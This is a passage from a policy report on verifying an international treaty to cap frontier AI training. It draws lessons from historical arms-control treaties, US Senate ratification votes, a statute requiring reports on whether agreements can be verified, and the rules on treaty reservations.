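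These cases suggest that a refusal to open data centres would be weak evidence of cheating. China might refuse because inspectors could steal a model, see military work on the same chips, or discover that it had fewer advanced chips than people thought. Washington might read the refusal as a sign of guilt, as it did with Iraq. Governments could reduce the risk with checks that reveal only a yes or no, such as the proposed neutral data centre. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor, but it would have to be impartial and, unlike the UN inspectors in Iraq, secure against spies.

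Frontier AI differs in important ways from the weapons in their theory. They argue that a state can always prove its compliance by giving enough access, but inspectors with complete access to a laboratory could still miss an idea for a better algorithm. They also assume that everyone immediately learns when a state acquires the new weapon, because that state has a strong reason to show its power. But a state with a far superior model might prefer to use it quietly. And an inspector who stole a model would acquire the capability that the treaty was meant to limit.

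The theory also leaves out the danger that a weapon poses to its owner. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm, but they do not show what happens when both fear the weapon. Shared fear would make cheating less attractive, so the two states could manage with less intrusive inspections.

### Military and civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe extend this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and each visit exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

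They apply these tests to 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods as the technology changed. The worst combination is a technology that is widely used and whose military uses look civilian. They call this the "dead zone" and find five examples: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, and the more recent forms of biological weapons, space technology and drones. States agreed to limits on only one of them, biological weapons, in a treaty with no means of verification. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a verified AI treaty, but it suggests that any agreement governments do reach in the dead zone may well be unverified.

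Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it would face "insurmountable challenges". They probably overstate what their evidence shows. They have only five examples, and their data exclude technologies, such as electricity, that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves. They describe AI as this kind of enabling technology, so they are applying their theory beyond the cases they studied.

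Their distinction also matters less for some AI agreements than for others. To enforce a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to tell military models from civilian ones. A cap on all large training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would only have to tell large runs from other computing. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that governments in the 1930s could have made secret tank production easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles. The cost to the economy would have been enormous. A cap on frontier AI would cost less, because people could keep using existing models, but the companies that hope to profit from better ones would still object.

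A technology can also leave the dead zone or enter it. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets used similar boosters and launch pads, and the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze. By the 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets launched from well-known sites, so intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. Satellites entered the dead zone as their military and civilian uses grew more alike. Governments could make AI easier to monitor by restricting the training of the largest models to a few dedicated sites.

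For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe favor limiting what states do instead of what they possess. For example, the United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Each would notice a blackout without inspecting any laboratory, though proving who caused it might be hard. But a state could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a late response would not help if the damage were the release of an AI system that nobody could control.

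### Repeated dealings and reputation

The opening example treats the promise as a single decision, but governments deal with each other for decades. Suppose that A and B face the same choice repeatedly, that each values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff today, and that either state will race from then on if it discovers the other has cheated. With no shared danger, restraint is the better choice if each violation has at least about a 6% chance of being discovered before the next round. If racing alone is worth 10, the chance must be at least 39%. Repeated dealings can therefore make very poor monitoring sufficient, but some monitoring is still needed because a state cannot retaliate for cheating it never discovers.

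Repeated dealings also make a promise believable only if each side expects future dealings to matter. A cheater who expected to win permanently would not care about later retaliation, so repeated dealings support promises about incident reports or AI-enabled attacks much better than promises not to build superintelligence.

An upcoming change of leader can also make a government care less about the long term, since a president near the end of a term may not expect to face the consequences of cheating. But the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest can also enable adversaries to reach arms control agreements, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of a book by Jane Vaynman. If so, a new American president in 2029 could threaten an existing promise but also create an opportunity for a new agreement.

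A government that broke an AI promise might damage its reputation and find it harder to negotiate on trade or nuclear weapons. This gives small states that depend on many agreements a stronger reason to comply than great powers have, because other governments can rarely avoid dealing with great powers. The damage also depends on others discovering the violation, and a government might think the advantage was worth the embarrassment.

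### Signals that a racer would not send

A state can make its promise more believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a state planning to race. Suppose A puts the danger of catastrophe at 20%. If A can persuade B to join it in restraint instead of racing, A's payoff rises from −1.2 to 3, a gain of 4.2. If A thought there was no danger and planned to race, persuading B to hold back would raise A's payoff from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. A signal that reduced A's payoff by between 3 and 4.2 would therefore be worth sending only if A's fear was sincere.

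But such a signal would use up most of what A gained from restraint. A better signal would do little harm to an honest state and a lot to a cheater. For example, a state could let employees speak freely to foreign inspectors, which is much more dangerous for a government with a secret programme. Sending large numbers of training chips abroad would also hurt a racer more, though it would be expensive for everyone. Speeches about the dangers of AI require almost no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence, as are laws that a government can ignore in secret.

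Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* warns that a government that seems too eager for arms control may invite its rival to demand concessions on other disputes. If the United States closed a large data centre to show good faith, China might then ask for looser export controls. Governments may therefore hide their fear of AI to protect their bargaining position, which makes it harder for each to learn that the other shares that fear.

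### What each side can learn on its own

Governments can usually check a promise to some extent even without inspections, because they spy on each other. In the original example, where racing alone was worth 4, a one-in-three chance of catching a violation in time was enough. According to a declassified document from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, some American arms control officials believed by 1965 that the United States could verify limits on missile launchers without visiting Soviet territory. Soviet spokesmen were still calling satellite spying unlawful in 1960, but the two countries relied on it for their 1972 agreements.

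Using only its own intelligence, China could probably check American compliance with an AI treaty better than the United States could check Chinese compliance. American researchers change jobs, talk to journalists and publish some of their work, so China can learn a good deal about American laboratories. The United States has less access to Chinese ones. The same treaty could therefore be believable to China but not to the United States, even if both intended to comply.

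Intelligence agencies also have to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. As Schelling explained in *The strategy of conflict*, a warning system with a fixed budget can usually miss fewer threats only by raising more false alarms, or the reverse. If American analysts treated every unexplained rise in a data centre's electricity use as a violation, they would catch more cheating but also accuse China when it was running permitted models for more customers. A false accusation could start the race that the promise was meant to prevent. If they waited for proof, they might get it only after the prohibited model was finished.

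## Earlier arms treaties without verification: the votes and what followed

The US Senate has approved three well-known treaties on war and weapons that had little or no verification, and only one senator voted against any of them. Two treaties with international inspectors met far more opposition, and the Senate rejected one of them. A treaty can therefore win approval without verification, but states' record of keeping their promises afterward is less encouraging.

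| Treaty | Checks when the Senate voted | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg–Briand Pact | None | 85–1, January 15, 1929 | Japan, Italy and Germany openly broke it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Complaints to the UN Security Council | 90–0, December 16, 1974 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Measurements and inspections at test sites | 98–0, September 25, 1990 | No proven violation |
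| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspections | 74–26, April 24, 1997 | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria broke it |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Global sensors and inspections | 48–51, October 13, 1999 | Not in force; few known tests since |
| Moscow Treaty | None of its own | 95–0, March 6, 2003 | Both countries made the cuts |

### Two treaties that asked for very little

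The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 committed governments to renounce war as an instrument of national policy and to settle their disputes peacefully. It had no inspectors, court or penalties. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, had wanted a pact between France and the United States alone. According to the National Museum of American Diplomacy, President Coolidge and his secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, feared that this would oblige the United States to fight for France, so Kellogg proposed inviting every country. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that including every country made the pact largely ineffective, and that few senators thought it would change how states behaved.

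Voteview's *70th Congress > Senate > Vote 143*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, shows that the Senate approved the Kellogg Treaty by 85 to 1. The one opponent was John Blaine of Wisconsin, according to Dominion (1929), a New Zealand newspaper. Papers Past's *Kellogg Treaty*, another press report of the time, describes many senators explaining why they would vote for a treaty they believed would not work. Carter Glass of Virginia said he did not think it was worth a postage stamp. Three weeks after approving the treaty, the Senate voted to build 15 new cruisers.

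Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, although both had joined the pact. Neither declared war, and National Review's *The Day in History* suggests that the pact encouraged aggressors to skip the declaration. Inspectors would have made no difference, because the other parties already knew about the violations and did too little to stop them.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required more, but only what both governments already intended to do. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Neither had to destroy the warheads it removed. The treaty had no verification of its own, although inspections under the START treaty of 1991 continued until December 2009. President George W. Bush had announced the American cuts in November 2001 and thought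 a treaty unnecessary.

The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) records 95 votes for the nuclear reductions treaty, none against and five senators not voting. Some senators wanted a better treaty but preferred this one to none. One proposed amendment lost by only 50 votes to 45, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed further changes because the White House had agreed to support the committee's own additions.

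Both countries kept the promise they made in the Moscow Treaty. The United States got below the upper limit in 2009. When New START replaced the treaty in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and the United States 1,800, under somewhat different counting rules. This is weak evidence that unverified promises work, since both governments had wanted to make the cuts.

### Why the Senate accepted the biological convention

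The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. An inspector who found the anthrax would still have to work out what it was for, just as an inspector who found chips in a data centre would have to work out what they were used for.

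According to the State Department's history of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare in November 1969, before the main negotiations. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. The United States preferred separate treaties, because armies had used chemical weapons and many states kept them as a deterrent. It argued that these states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The United States was therefore already asking for stronger verification for chemical weapons, which were more useful, than for biological weapons.

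France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate, but it banned biological weapons in its own law the following year. China called the convention a "sham".

Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, and the Foreign Relations Committee held it for more than two years. The delay was over the Geneva Protocol of 1925, not verification. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and senators were waiting for the administration to resolve a dispute about whether it covered tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The administration said it did not, but in December 1974 President Ford offered to give up most first use of them as a matter of national policy.

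Fred Iklé, the director of the government's arms control agency, presented this offer to the committee and asked it to approve both treaties. In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he admitted that the biological convention, especially its ban on development, would be difficult to verify in closed societies. He gave three reasons to accept it anyway: the weapons had doubtful military value, since their effects were unpredictable and nobody had experience using them; they were morally repugnant; and a widely accepted ban could prevent secret competition in the science, leaving it open to international cooperation.

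Iklé added that if the United States refused to ratify, it would not benefit from other countries being legally bound not to make weapons it had already given up. But he warned senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for agreements where "these special conditions would not obtain". Six days later, the Senate approved the convention by 90 votes to none, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*, and approved the Geneva Protocol by the same margin.

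Iklé's reasoning was sound if biological weapons were useless to everyone. He also told the committee that the United States had destroyed its entire stockpile, which was not quite true. In 1975, a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. The amount was tiny, but the case shows that a government can break its own promise without its leaders knowing.

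### The Soviet programme

The Soviet military thought more highly of biological weapons than Iklé did. In the early 1970s, while countries were signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

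Distrust may have been one reason. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the American programme continued in secret. If Soviet leaders thought the same, neither the American promise nor the destruction of American stocks gave them a reason to hold back.

The first strong sign of the programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly questioned this explanation in 1980 but could not disprove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, investigated and for years found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he was able to take a team to Sverdlovsk, where they found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind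 of the laboratory on the same day.

A second American accusation, made by the Reagan administration in 1981, was much weaker. It said that the Soviet Union was supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists concluded that the "yellow rain" offered as evidence was mostly bee droppings. Without an agreed way to investigate, the United States struggled to prove its first accusation, which was correct, and damaged its credibility by making this one, which was probably false.

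The most important evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme in detail. The American and British governments confronted Soviet leaders in private, and in 1991 sent experts to some of the sites. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories, and the US State Department still accuses it of maintaining an offensive programme.

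The convention entered into force in March 1975, four years before the accident and more than fourteen before the defection. Detection that slow would be disastrous if a weapon could give its owner a decisive advantage sooner. The United States survived this failure because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Pasechnik's case supports the hope that whistleblowers could expose a secret AI programme, but the programme he exposed employed tens of thousands of people and had run for well over a decade before he came forward.

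The convention's complaints procedure was of little use because complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, notes that only Russia has ever invoked the procedure, in 2022, when it made discredited accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The article also lists Iraq as a violator. Iraq did build biological weapons in the 1980s, but it had signed the convention without ratifying it, and until it ratified in 1991 it had only a signatory's interim duty.

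### How the United States came to reject verification

The parties tried to repair the convention gradually. They agreed on voluntary exchanges of data in 1986, asked experts to study verification in 1991, and began work on a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations at short notice if another party suspected a violation.

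In July 2001, Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, announced that the United States could not accept the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with amendments. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheater, because equipment for making weapons looks like that for making vaccines, and that visits would expose American defensive research and drug companies' commercial secrets. Other governments saw little point in a protocol without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

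The draft's supporters thought imperfect visits would at least make cheating riskier, and they suspected the US government was hiding more than trade secrets. In September 2001, the New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called this defensive research, which the convention allows, but inspectors might well have asked about it. The dispute fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too little to expose cheating and still too much for the host to accept.

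This history should worry anyone who would ratify an AI treaty now and add verification later. The verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed twenty-six years after the convention entered into force, before reaching a Senate vote. It failed because of the United States, which had complained most about Soviet cheating. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, so the attempt to add the verification that negotiators left out in 1972 was still going on.

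### Fourteen years of argument about the Threshold Test Ban

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Ford sent it to the Senate in 1976 with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, but the Senate did not vote on either for fourteen years. Both countries said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

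Each side had to judge the other's tests from a distance by measuring seismic waves. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, from its magnitude, *m*, with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*,

where *a* depends on the rock under the test site and *b* is roughly 0.75. American analysts knew the rock in Nevada, which weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore looked larger when it was Soviet. Suppose the analysts' value of *a* was 0.3 too low. They would overestimate every yield by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup>, or about 2.5, and a permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 377.

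In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and insisted on better verification before ratification. Many seismologists thought the administration was overestimating the size of Soviet explosions because it had not allowed enough for the difference in rock between the American and Soviet test sites. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found that seismic measurements of Soviet tests were consistent with compliance. That summer, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

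A new protocol in June 1990 provided for on-site measurement of larger tests and inspections of some smaller ones. In September the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none and its companion by the same margin (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*). Verification had removed the opposition. It probably changed Soviet behaviour little, since the Soviet Union seems to have been complying already. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

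### Inspections and 26 votes against the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had much stronger verification than any earlier global disarmament treaty, including inspections at short notice. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention*, stressed that the Reagan administration had started the negotiations and the Bush administration had signed the treaty. Still, 26 senators, all Republicans, voted against it, while 29 Republicans and all 45 Democrats voted in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*.

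Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention doubted that inspectors would find small secret stocks, and the director of the CIA had said in 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting them. They also objected that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not joined. They weren't trying to keep American chemical weapons, which Congress had already ordered the army to destroy. A long list of ratification conditions helped win over enough doubters. Better verification gave senators more to argue about, because they could now ask whether particular inspections would work.

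By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks under inspection. But Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again. Russia reported destroying its last declared weapons in 2017. The next year, a nerve agent poisoned three people in Salisbury, England, and a few months later two more in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspections did not prevent these attacks, but they gave other governments independent evidence about them.

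### The test ban and the limits of detection

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. Its network of 321 monitoring stations detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and collects radioactive particles. A party can request an on-site inspection if the data look suspicious. Verification was still one of the main arguments against the treaty, although few treaties have had better arrangements for detecting violations.

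A country could try to hide a test by keeping it very small, disguising it as a mining blast, or setting it off in a large underground cavity. Such a cavity can weaken the seismic signal about seventyfold, so that a one-kiloton explosion looks like a 14-ton one. Supporters admitted that the network might miss a hidden test, but said the network would still add to American intelligence, particularly in places where the United States could not put its own sensors. They also argued that a cheater would learn little from tests small enough to escape notice.

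Opponents believed that even small tests by other countries could matter, because the United States would obey the ban strictly. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if others tested up to the limit of detection. An article on the website of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that ratification would probably make the American arsenal less reliable without similarly restricting other nuclear powers. Dodge and Hochberg now make much the same argument about AI.

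The opponents' other main concern was that the United States might not be able to keep its warheads reliable without ever testing one. The government planned to rely on computer simulations and tests of components, at a cost of about $4.5 billion a year. The head of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called this programme an excellent bet but not a sure thing, which was unlikely to reassure senators who wanted certainty before accepting a permanent ban.

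Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 32 Nobel laureates in physics supported the treaty, and two societies of earth scientists vouched for its sensors. Six former Republican defence secretaries opposed it, as did Henry Kissinger on the day of the vote. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, briefed Republican senators, and several insiders credited him with persuading many of them.

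### How the vote came about

*How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) is a detailed account by a campaigner for the treaty. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, including the Kyoto climate treaty. For two years the committee held no hearings devoted to the test ban.

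In the summer of 1999, all 45 Democratic senators publicly demanded hearings. They didn't know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, was collecting promises to vote against the treaty. By the end of September he had 42, eight more than he needed to defeat it. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, then offered the Democrats a quick vote. They accepted on October 1, with four hearings and 14 hours of debate to follow. Refusing would have made them look foolish after months of demanding action, and some hoped that wavering Republicans would not dare to cast the deciding votes against a popular treaty.

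Within days, the Democrats realized they would lose. Clinton asked Lott to postpone the vote, and 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking for the same. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and some Republicans would not give it unless Clinton promised in writing not to raise the treaty again during his presidency, which he refused to do. A procedural motion could still have kept the treaty off the floor, but every Republican, including those who had signed the letter, voted to proceed.

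The Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, with one senator voting "present" (*Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, Congressional Record, 1999). Four Republicans supported the treaty and no Democrat opposed it. Kagan (1999), in *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour*, praised the rejection as responsible and courageous, while Clinton blamed partisanship. Kimball partly blames Clinton, who had not appointed anyone to coordinate a campaign for the treaty. The treaty failed even though 82% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve it, according to a June 1999 poll that Kimball cites.

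Kyl's count suggests the treaty would have failed in October 1999 even without the rushed schedule, but more time might have changed some votes. Richard Lugar, a Republican who usually supported arms control, opposed the treaty and also complained about the hurried and politicized process, so neither politics nor doubts about the treaty fully explain his vote.

### What scientists found afterwards

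In 2000, Clinton's adviser on the treaty asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical concerns raised in the Senate debate. Its 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, came from a panel that included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association. The panel found that the United States could keep its arsenal reliable without explosive tests. According to the Belfer Center's *Technical Issues Related to Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the panel also concluded that adversaries could not make significant progress through tests too small to detect.

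A second panel's report, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), went further. It found that a country in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep a test below one kiloton to limit its risk of detection by the international network to 10%, even if it muffled the explosion in a perfect cavity. American intelligence could detect tests better than the network could. A new weapon may also need several tests. If each of five tests carried an independent 10% risk, the network would have about a 41% chance of detecting at least one.

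These findings largely rebut the claim that a rival could gain a major advantage by cheating, but they don't show that anyone can verify a ban on explosions of every size. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. The two sides in 1999 were partly arguing about different standards of verification. Opponents were right that some violations would go unnoticed, but the United States could probably tolerate them, as supporters argued. The supporters' standard is closer to Nitze's definition of effective verification.

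The treaty cannot enter into force until the United States and several other countries ratify it. Yet in the 25 years after the Senate's vote, North Korea was the only country known to have conducted a nuclear explosion. Most of the Republicans who had rejected the treaty wanted the United States to continue its voluntary halt to testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). They accepted an unverified policy that a president could end at any time but not a permanent treaty with inspectors. In October 2025, Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

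### The duty to report on verifiability

Since 1977, Congress has required the executive branch to tell it how well arms agreements can be verified. Under the current law, *Verification of compliance* (22 U.S.C. 2577), the secretary of state must report how well the United States can verify each part of an arms control, non-proliferation or disarmament agreement it has concluded. The secretary must report again if that ability deteriorates significantly after the agreement enters into force.

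Congress can also request an assessment before anyone signs an agreement. If the United States makes or receives a formal proposal, the chair or the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee can, acting alone, require a report on how much of it can be verified. A separate provision requires annual reports on whether other countries are keeping their existing agreements.

The law requires the secretary of state to assume that the other side could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its normal practices to obstruct monitoring. For a one-page ban on large training runs, the State Department would have to assume that China might hide data centres underground, split a run over many sites and disguise its electricity use. The resulting report would strengthen the case of the treaty's opponents. The negotiators could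 make the report somewhat more favourable by prohibiting concealment, even if they did not agree on inspections.

However, the law requires only a report, so the Senate can approve an agreement that the secretary of state considers impossible to verify. The reporting duty was more than 25 years old when the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty without a vote against it. In November 1999, Congress slightly weakened the law's opening words by removing "adequately" from the stated aim of ensuring that agreements can be "adequately verified". It is also unclear whether a limit on commercial AI training would count as arms control. If it would not, the duty might not apply.

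### Why senators voted as they did

The easiest explanation for the unanimous votes is that the United States gave up little. The Kellogg–Briand Pact left it free to defend itself, Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, and Bush had already decided on the cuts in the Moscow Treaty. The Geneva Protocol allows an unusually good comparison because the Senate considered the same text twice, and that text had no verification. In the 1920s, the committee supported it, but heavy lobbying by the army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry kept it from coming to a vote, according to NTI. In 1974, after the president had settled which weapons American forces could keep using, the Senate approved it 90 to 0.

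However, the chemical convention also required the United States to give up little, and 26 senators still voted against it. The START treaty, by contrast, required deep cuts in American nuclear forces, but it had detailed inspections and passed by 93 votes to 6, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). Its successor, START II, passed by 87 to 4 in 1996, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619*. Senators probably care more about verification when a treaty takes away something the armed forces want.

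The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space fits this pattern, except that the United States could detect violations itself, because such explosions spread radioactive debris and other signals far beyond a country's borders. The treaty had no inspections and some military leaders disliked it, but the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Presidential backing is necessary but does not guarantee success. Presidents supported all six treaties in the table, including the one that failed, the test ban, though Clinton began campaigning for it very late.

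The president's party may matter more. Republican administrations signed all the treaties in the table except the test ban. A Republican president can win over Republican senators who would distrust the same agreement from a Democrat, and most Democrats tend to support arms control anyway. New START, which President Obama signed in 2010, had inspections, but 26 senators, all Republicans, voted against it. START II is an exception, because Clinton's Republican predecessor signed it but it passed easily under Clinton. If the pattern holds, Trump would have a better chance than a Democratic successor of getting an AI treaty through the Senate, but he does not currently want one.

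### How little six treaties can prove

Of the six treaties in the table, the Senate approved all three that had no real verification when it voted, and two of the three that had strong verification. These votes are compatible with almost any view of how much senators care about verification. If verification made no difference and one of the six had to fail, there would be a one in two chance that it had strong verification. If each unverified treaty had only an even chance of approval, all three would pass one time in eight.

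The votes are not independent either. Lott had supported the chemical convention in 1997, and conservatives' anger afterwards made him determined not to repeat the experience with the test ban. The treaties also come from very different times. Senators in 1929 had no satellites, nuclear weapons or statutory reports on verifiability to consider.

A larger problem is that presidents and committees decide which treaties come to a vote, so counting only the votes makes missing verification look less harmful than it was. By 1989, the Threshold Test Ban had waited thirteen years for better checks, and it would look like a failure for unverified treaties if the record ended there. The second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, SALT II, never reached a vote. After the Iranian revolution closed two American listening posts, critics doubted that the United States could monitor the treaty,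 and President Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

The record on compliance is just as thin. Of the three unverified treaties, states openly broke one, secretly broke another and kept the third. Syria broke a treaty that did have inspectors. States' aims seem to explain these results better than the presence or absence of verification, but nobody can know how many violations remain undiscovered. The biological convention might have looked like a success for several more years if Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad.

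None of these cases closely matches a treaty to limit frontier AI. The Senate has never voted on an agreement to give up something the armed forces badly wanted when neither inspectors nor American intelligence could reliably detect cheating. Iklé persuaded senators to accept an unverifiable ban by telling them the weapon was of doubtful use, and few people in Washington would say that about advanced AI.

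## Reservations, ratification conditions and withdrawal

A legislature that doubts a treaty can still approve it but exclude part of it, instruct its government how to carry it out, or count on being able to withdraw. The US Senate has more freedom to do this than the British or European Parliament.

Senators can add four kinds of statement to their approval.

| Statement | Effect | Example for a cap on training runs |
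|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Excludes or changes part of the treaty for the state that makes it | The cap does not apply to military laboratories |
| Understanding | Explains how the state reads an unclear term | A "training run" includes any later training of the same model |
| Declaration | Announces a policy, or makes a choice that the treaty offers | The United States will seek inspections within three years |
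| Ratification condition | Requires something of the state's own executive | The president must report on compliance every year |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a statement that excludes or changes a treaty's legal effect is a reservation "however phrased or named". If the Senate attached an "understanding" that the cap does not cover the armed forces, other parties could treat it as a reservation.

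When Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, it declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. This declaration sounds like a reservation but is not one, because the convention lets each state specify the territory where it applies.

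### How reservations affect the other parties

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to make a reservation when it signs or ratifies a treaty, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation, the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation excluding military laboratories from an AI cap would probably be incompatible, since a secret military programme is one of the main things the other parties fear.

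Under Article 20, each party to a large treaty decides for itself whether to accept another state's reservation, and a party that doesn't object within twelve months is treated as having accepted it. A state that objects still has treaty relations with the reserving state unless it clearly refuses them. A reservation needs every party's acceptance when only a few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the basis that all would apply the whole of it. A cap agreed by the United States, China, Britain and the EU would almost certainly fall under this rule, so China could block an American reservation. A reservation to a treaty between two countries is in practice a request to renegotiate it.

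Reservations are also reciprocal. Under Article 21, if China accepted an American exemption for military laboratories, China could claim the same exemption in its dealings with the United States. A reservation that senators wanted in order to protect American military research would therefore have freed Chinese military research as well. Under Articles 22 and 23, a state must make its reservations in writing and confirm at ratification any that it made when signing, and it can withdraw them at any time.

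The Council of Europe convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state adapt its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The MIRI draft's articles on revision and withdrawal do not mention reservations. If a final treaty did not restrict reservations elsewhere, the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, and governments would probably argue about which reservations defeated the treaty's purpose.

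### The 28 conditions on the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to its articles, so in 1997 the Senate used ratification conditions instead. According to the Congressional Record, months of negotiation produced 33 conditions, and negotiators on both sides supported 28 of them. The Senate dropped the other five, which the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* calls "killer" conditions because they would have prevented the president from ratifying. One would have required him to certify that American intelligence could detect militarily significant violations with high confidence, which the CIA director had already said he could not claim.

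The 28 remaining conditions are together almost as long as the convention. An earlier version, in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, separated 7 conditions from 11 declarations. The final text lists them all as conditions, although some only express the "sense of the Senate".

The resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) sets detailed requirements for the president. Each year he must certify that the convention is not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. He must submit any amendment to the Senate as a new treaty. Inspectors need a warrant if an American site refuses them entry, and the United States pays no more than $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, towards the inspecting organization's regular costs, with some exceptions.

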